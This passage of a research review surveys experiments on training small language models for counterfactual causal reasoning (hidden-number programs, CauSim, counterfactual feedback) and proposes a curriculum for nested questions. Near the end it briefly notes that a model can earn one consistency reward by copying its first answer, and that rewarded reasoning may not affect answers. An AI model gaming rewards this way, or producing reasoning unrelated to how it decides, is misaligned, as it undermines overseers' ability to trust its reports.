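Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on their programs with a hidden number. The training programs contained only if-else branches. One group learned to imitate reasoning that a stronger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote for 5,500 problems. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem 24 times and earns a reward only when its list of possible outputs is exactly right.

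These are the exact-match percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Type of program | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, branching (as in training) | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Long, branching | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| Loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both worked well on familiar programs. Reinforcement learning carried over better to unfamiliar ones, and with three hidden numbers it brought the model level with an untrained Qwen model ten times its size. But the model still scored only 8.1% on programs with loops. Imitation did even worse on these, although the model that wrote the reasoning being imitated solves 63.1% of them.

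In tests by Vashishtha and colleagues, imitation helped models much less than reinforcement learning did on programs with a new structure. But it still improved all three models on programs with three hidden numbers, and the 7-billion-parameter model's drop on loops amounts to about six questions out of 480. These scores don't support the researchers' claim that imitation mostly hurt performance on problems with a new structure. On familiar programs, however, the smallest model did better with imitation, scoring 44.4% compared with 20.2% after reinforcement learning.

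The comparison isn't quite even. The imitation group went through its 5,500 examples twice, while the reinforcement learning settings imply 576,000 attempts per model. The reinforcement learning setup also limited each attempt to 2,000 tokens, which may have discouraged the long search that a loop program can require.

The most encouraging result is that training on code improved performance on the word problems about trays and fees. Before training, the three models solved 9%, 22% and 39% of them. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy for all three models, with larger gains for larger models, while imitation did not help any of them. Some of these problems, including Ravi's, can be solved with simple proportions, so better arithmetic may explain part of the gain.

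None of the training problems was nested. Each changed a single input once, so the experiment shows that practice can improve abduction, but not whether it would help a model combine two imagined cases.

### The right plan, the wrong sum

Vashishtha and colleagues also had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning separately for planning (inferring the hidden number before making the change) and execution (calculating correctly). Models trained with reinforcement learning had the highest planning marks on all four types of program, but their execution marks fell sharply on loops and on programs with three hidden numbers. Models trained by imitation planned worse on unfamiliar programs, where they went back to assuming a value or splitting the problem into endless cases.

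This suggests that reinforcement learning taught the strategy and that calculation now limits the models. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the planning score penalises a model for trying values one by one, which is often a sensible way to solve a loop program. "Calculation" also covers both running a loop forwards and working backwards from its output. Models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o, mostly solved over 70% of the loop programs when they knew the hidden number and under 10% when they didn't, so their difficulty was in working backwards. The trained models may have the same difficulty.

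Lu and colleagues found less evidence of a learned strategy. Their models never attempted to infer the hidden background on counterfactual questions, either before or after reinforcement learning. The 3-billion-parameter model had rarely succeeded when it worked through the calculations, and it stopped doing them and gave only an answer.

Reinforcement learning of this kind compares a model's attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. A model with a 14% success rate has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. With a 1% success rate, the chance is 21%. A small model can apparently find the right answer by chance often enough to learn from problems with hidden numbers in a branching program, but not from problems with a twin network.

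### Larger problems in small steps

One remedy is to start training with problems the model can already solve. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) used GPT-5 to write causal models as Python programs with invented variable names, adding one variable at a time up to ten. Running a program gives the answer to any question about it, so the supply of training problems is practically unlimited. Qwen2.5-3B attempted the problems and was then trained on its own correct solutions.

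Training worked best when the language model started with causal models of two variables and moved up to four, six and eight, attempting each size after training on the one before. With the same number of problems, this worked better than training on only the smallest or only the largest causal models. It also worked better than having the untrained model attempt every problem at the start and then training it on its correct solutions in order of size. Both methods went from small to large, so the order alone can't explain the advantage. A model that has improved on four variables solves more six-variable problems, which gives it more correct solutions to train on.

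The table gives the percentage of interventional and counterfactual questions, combined, that each model answered correctly. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every variable right, not just the one of interest.

| Model | Invented names | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8 | 39.6 |
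| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

After this training, a very small model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the kind of problem it was trained on. On medical problems, which the training did not cover, it still did worse than Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model from the next generation that had no such training. A developer who wants better counterfactual reasoning might therefore gain more from switching to a newer model than from training an old one.

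Astorga and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B write its own causal models. It improved about as much from these as from GPT-5's, so a developer may not need a stronger model to supply the problems. It is unknown whether this holds for the strongest models, because the largest model in any of these training experiments has 32 billion parameters.

### Pairing what happened with what would have happened

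To judge whether an alert was necessary, an overseer needs to know both what happened that night and what would have happened without the alert. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Phi-3 mini, to answer both kinds of question. In their main puzzle, Anna is happy if she gets at least four candies, and Bill is happy if he gets at least six. Dave is happy if both of them are, or if he gets at least ten. Suppose Anna gets five, Bill seven and Dave two. Dave is happy, but he would not have been if Anna had been unhappy. A model must get both of these answers right to tell that Anna's happiness was necessary for Dave's.

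The simplest method was to imitate correct answers to both sorts of question. A second method sampled several answers and trained the model to prefer the correct ones. The third, causal consistency feedback, put both questions in one conversation and preferred pairs of answers that described the causal relationship correctly. Hüyük and colleagues then tested the methods on problems about cancer treatment, power-line faults and school mathematics. These are the average error rates, with the untrained model's errors set at 1:

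| Tested on | Imitation, facts only | Imitation, both | Preference, both | Consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same cause and effect | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| A new cause of the same effect | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| A new effect of the same cause | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 |
| A chain, after training on its two links | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Training on counterfactuals as well as facts roughly halved the errors on questions about the same cause and effect as in training. Part of this improvement could come from extra training data, because on these three problems the models trained on both saw twice as many questions. In the candy puzzle, where the number of questions was equal, models trained on both were still better at identifying sufficient causes.

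In the third row, the model made twice as many errors about a new effect of the same cause after consistency feedback as it had before any training. It may have learned how one outcome responds to the cause and expected other outcomes to respond the same way. For example, a model trained on how alerts affect outages could become worse at judging how alerts affect the engineer's sleep.

The last row is the most relevant to nested counterfactuals, because a solver answering a cross-world question about the outage has to combine the alert's effect on the checks with the checks' effect on the outage. Hüyük and colleagues found that models trained on the two links separately improved on the whole chain, although a question about the whole chain is still a single counterfactual.

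Dai and colleagues came closer to nested counterfactuals when they trained Qwen3-8B on UniCo. The model got much better at questions about direct and indirect effects, but it may just have learned a formula that answers most of them.

### Letting a program do the work

When the equations are available, a model could run code instead of doing the calculation itself. The prompts for the hidden-number programs rule this out with an instruction to reason "without using any external execution environment". If the model could run code, it could try every possible value of the hidden number, keep those that reproduce the observed output, and rerun the program with those values on the new input. A few lines of Python would do this for most of the loop programs that the trained 7-billion-parameter model got wrong.

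Nesting adds little to such a script. One night, the alert went out, the engineer checked three times, and the outage lasted five minutes. How long would the outage have lasted if the alert had gone out but the engineer had checked only as many times as she would have without it?

```
def checks(alert):
    return 1 + 2 * alert

def outage(alert, m, h):
    return 10 - 2 * m - alert + h

faults = [h for h in range(-5, 11) if outage(1, 3, h) == 5]
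answers = [outage(1, checks(0), h) for h in faults]
```

The first list contains only 2, the severity of the fault, and the second contains only 9, the correct answer. The nested counterfactual is now one function call inside another. The model could still misunderstand the question and write `checks(1)` instead of `checks(0)`, but a reviewer can easily see which one it wrote.

The harder part is turning a description into equations. Astorga and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B convert a scale for grading strokes into a program. The model succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts when it wrote the whole program at once and in 52 when it added one variable at a time. Chen and colleagues tried an external solver on CounterBench and got a score close to 50%, no better than guessing. Newer models write far better code, but a mistaken equation still gives a precise but wrong answer.

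If the question is about a language model's own behaviour, "one could just run the counterfactual" instead of asking the model, as Karvonen and colleagues remark about their prediction task. But if the question is about one particular night, the new run must also keep that night's hidden background conditions.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows how much it helps to use the observed outcome, in tests on simulated machines such as a boat that an unseen current pushes off course. The task was to find an action that would have reached the goal in the same conditions. A planner with a perfect simulator but no knowledge of what had happened found one in 14–23% of cases. A learned, less accurate simulator that used the observed outcome found one in 35–69%.

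Its method adds the simulator's predicted difference between the two actions to the observed outcome. For an ordinary fault, the outage model predicts eight minutes without an alert and three with one. The observed outage lasted five minutes, so the estimate without the alert is 5 + 8 − 3 = 10 minutes, which is correct. The method never infers the fault's severity. It would fail if a bad fault also made each check less useful, because the difference between the two actions would then depend on the fault.

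### When no tool can help

More computation doesn't help if nobody knows which causal model is right. As with the two casinos, causal models can match in every record and experiment but give different answers about what would have happened. *Counterfactual World Models* gives a simpler case. Suppose an action's outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Another action might have had the same outcome, or 1 minus that outcome, and the records would look the same either way. If the observed outcome was 0.9, the other action would have given 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second.

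A model with a code tool can write either version and run it correctly. To choose between them, it needs to know the mechanism, either from an engineer who understands the system or from a physical principle. Otherwise the best answer is a range, or a statement of what the answer depends on. Many of the open what-if questions that Wang and colleagues collected are even harder to answer, because nobody could write even two complete causal models of, for example, a Second World War that went differently.

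### A proposed curriculum for nested questions

These results suggest how one might train a model to reason about nested counterfactuals. The curriculum below is an untested proposal. It uses the outage equations, but real training would need thousands of different sets of equations.

| Stage | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing hidden | The fault was two minutes worse than usual. How long without an alert? | 10 |
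| 2. Hidden fault | The same question, with only the log of that night | 10 |
| 3. Stacked suppositions | No alert and, in that case, two checks? Now restore the alert but keep the two checks. | 8, then 7 |
| 4. Cross-world | With the alert, but only as many checks as without one? | 9 |
| 5. Missing equation | The same question, but nothing states how she responds to alerts | Can't be determined |

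The model would move to the next stage only once it could solve some of that stage's problems, since it can't learn from problems it always fails. Training would still include problems from earlier stages, partly so that the model didn't start answering "can't be determined" to everything. Each problem would appear first as code and later as an incident report, because Astorga and colleagues got their best results on medical descriptions by training on code and then on text.

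The reward should depend on the fault's severity and the number of checks as well as the final outage. This gives credit for the right steps and makes lucky answers rarer. It also avoids the weakness of double counterfactual consistency, the reward in *Better Think Thrice*, which a model can earn by copying its first answer. Even so, a model might find all three numbers without using the reasoning it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests for this by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and measuring how much the model's answer depends on what remains. It reports that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the reasoning affects them. An overseer who wants to rely on the reasoning should run that test too.

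After training, the model would have to pass tests on material it had never seen:

- equations with a different structure, including loops and effects that depend on each other
- one more layer of nesting than in training
- new effects of causes that appeared in training, where consistency feedback backfired
- incident reports by people who don't know the training format
- "didn't" questions, where the model should revise its view of the fault instead of holding it fixed

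Practice with any causal problems might raise scores on these tests, so higher scores alone would not show that the model had learned to handle nesting. As a control, a second copy of the model should train on the same number of flat questions, with as many steps and as much arithmetic. Suppose the original model gets 80% of flat questions and 60% of cross-world ones right, so its cross-world accuracy is 75% of its flat accuracy. If the second copy reaches 90% and 68%, that ratio is about 76%, and the copy has improved at causal problems in general. If the copy that followed the curriculum reaches 90% and 85%, the ratio is 94%, and training on nested questions has taught it something that flat questions did not.
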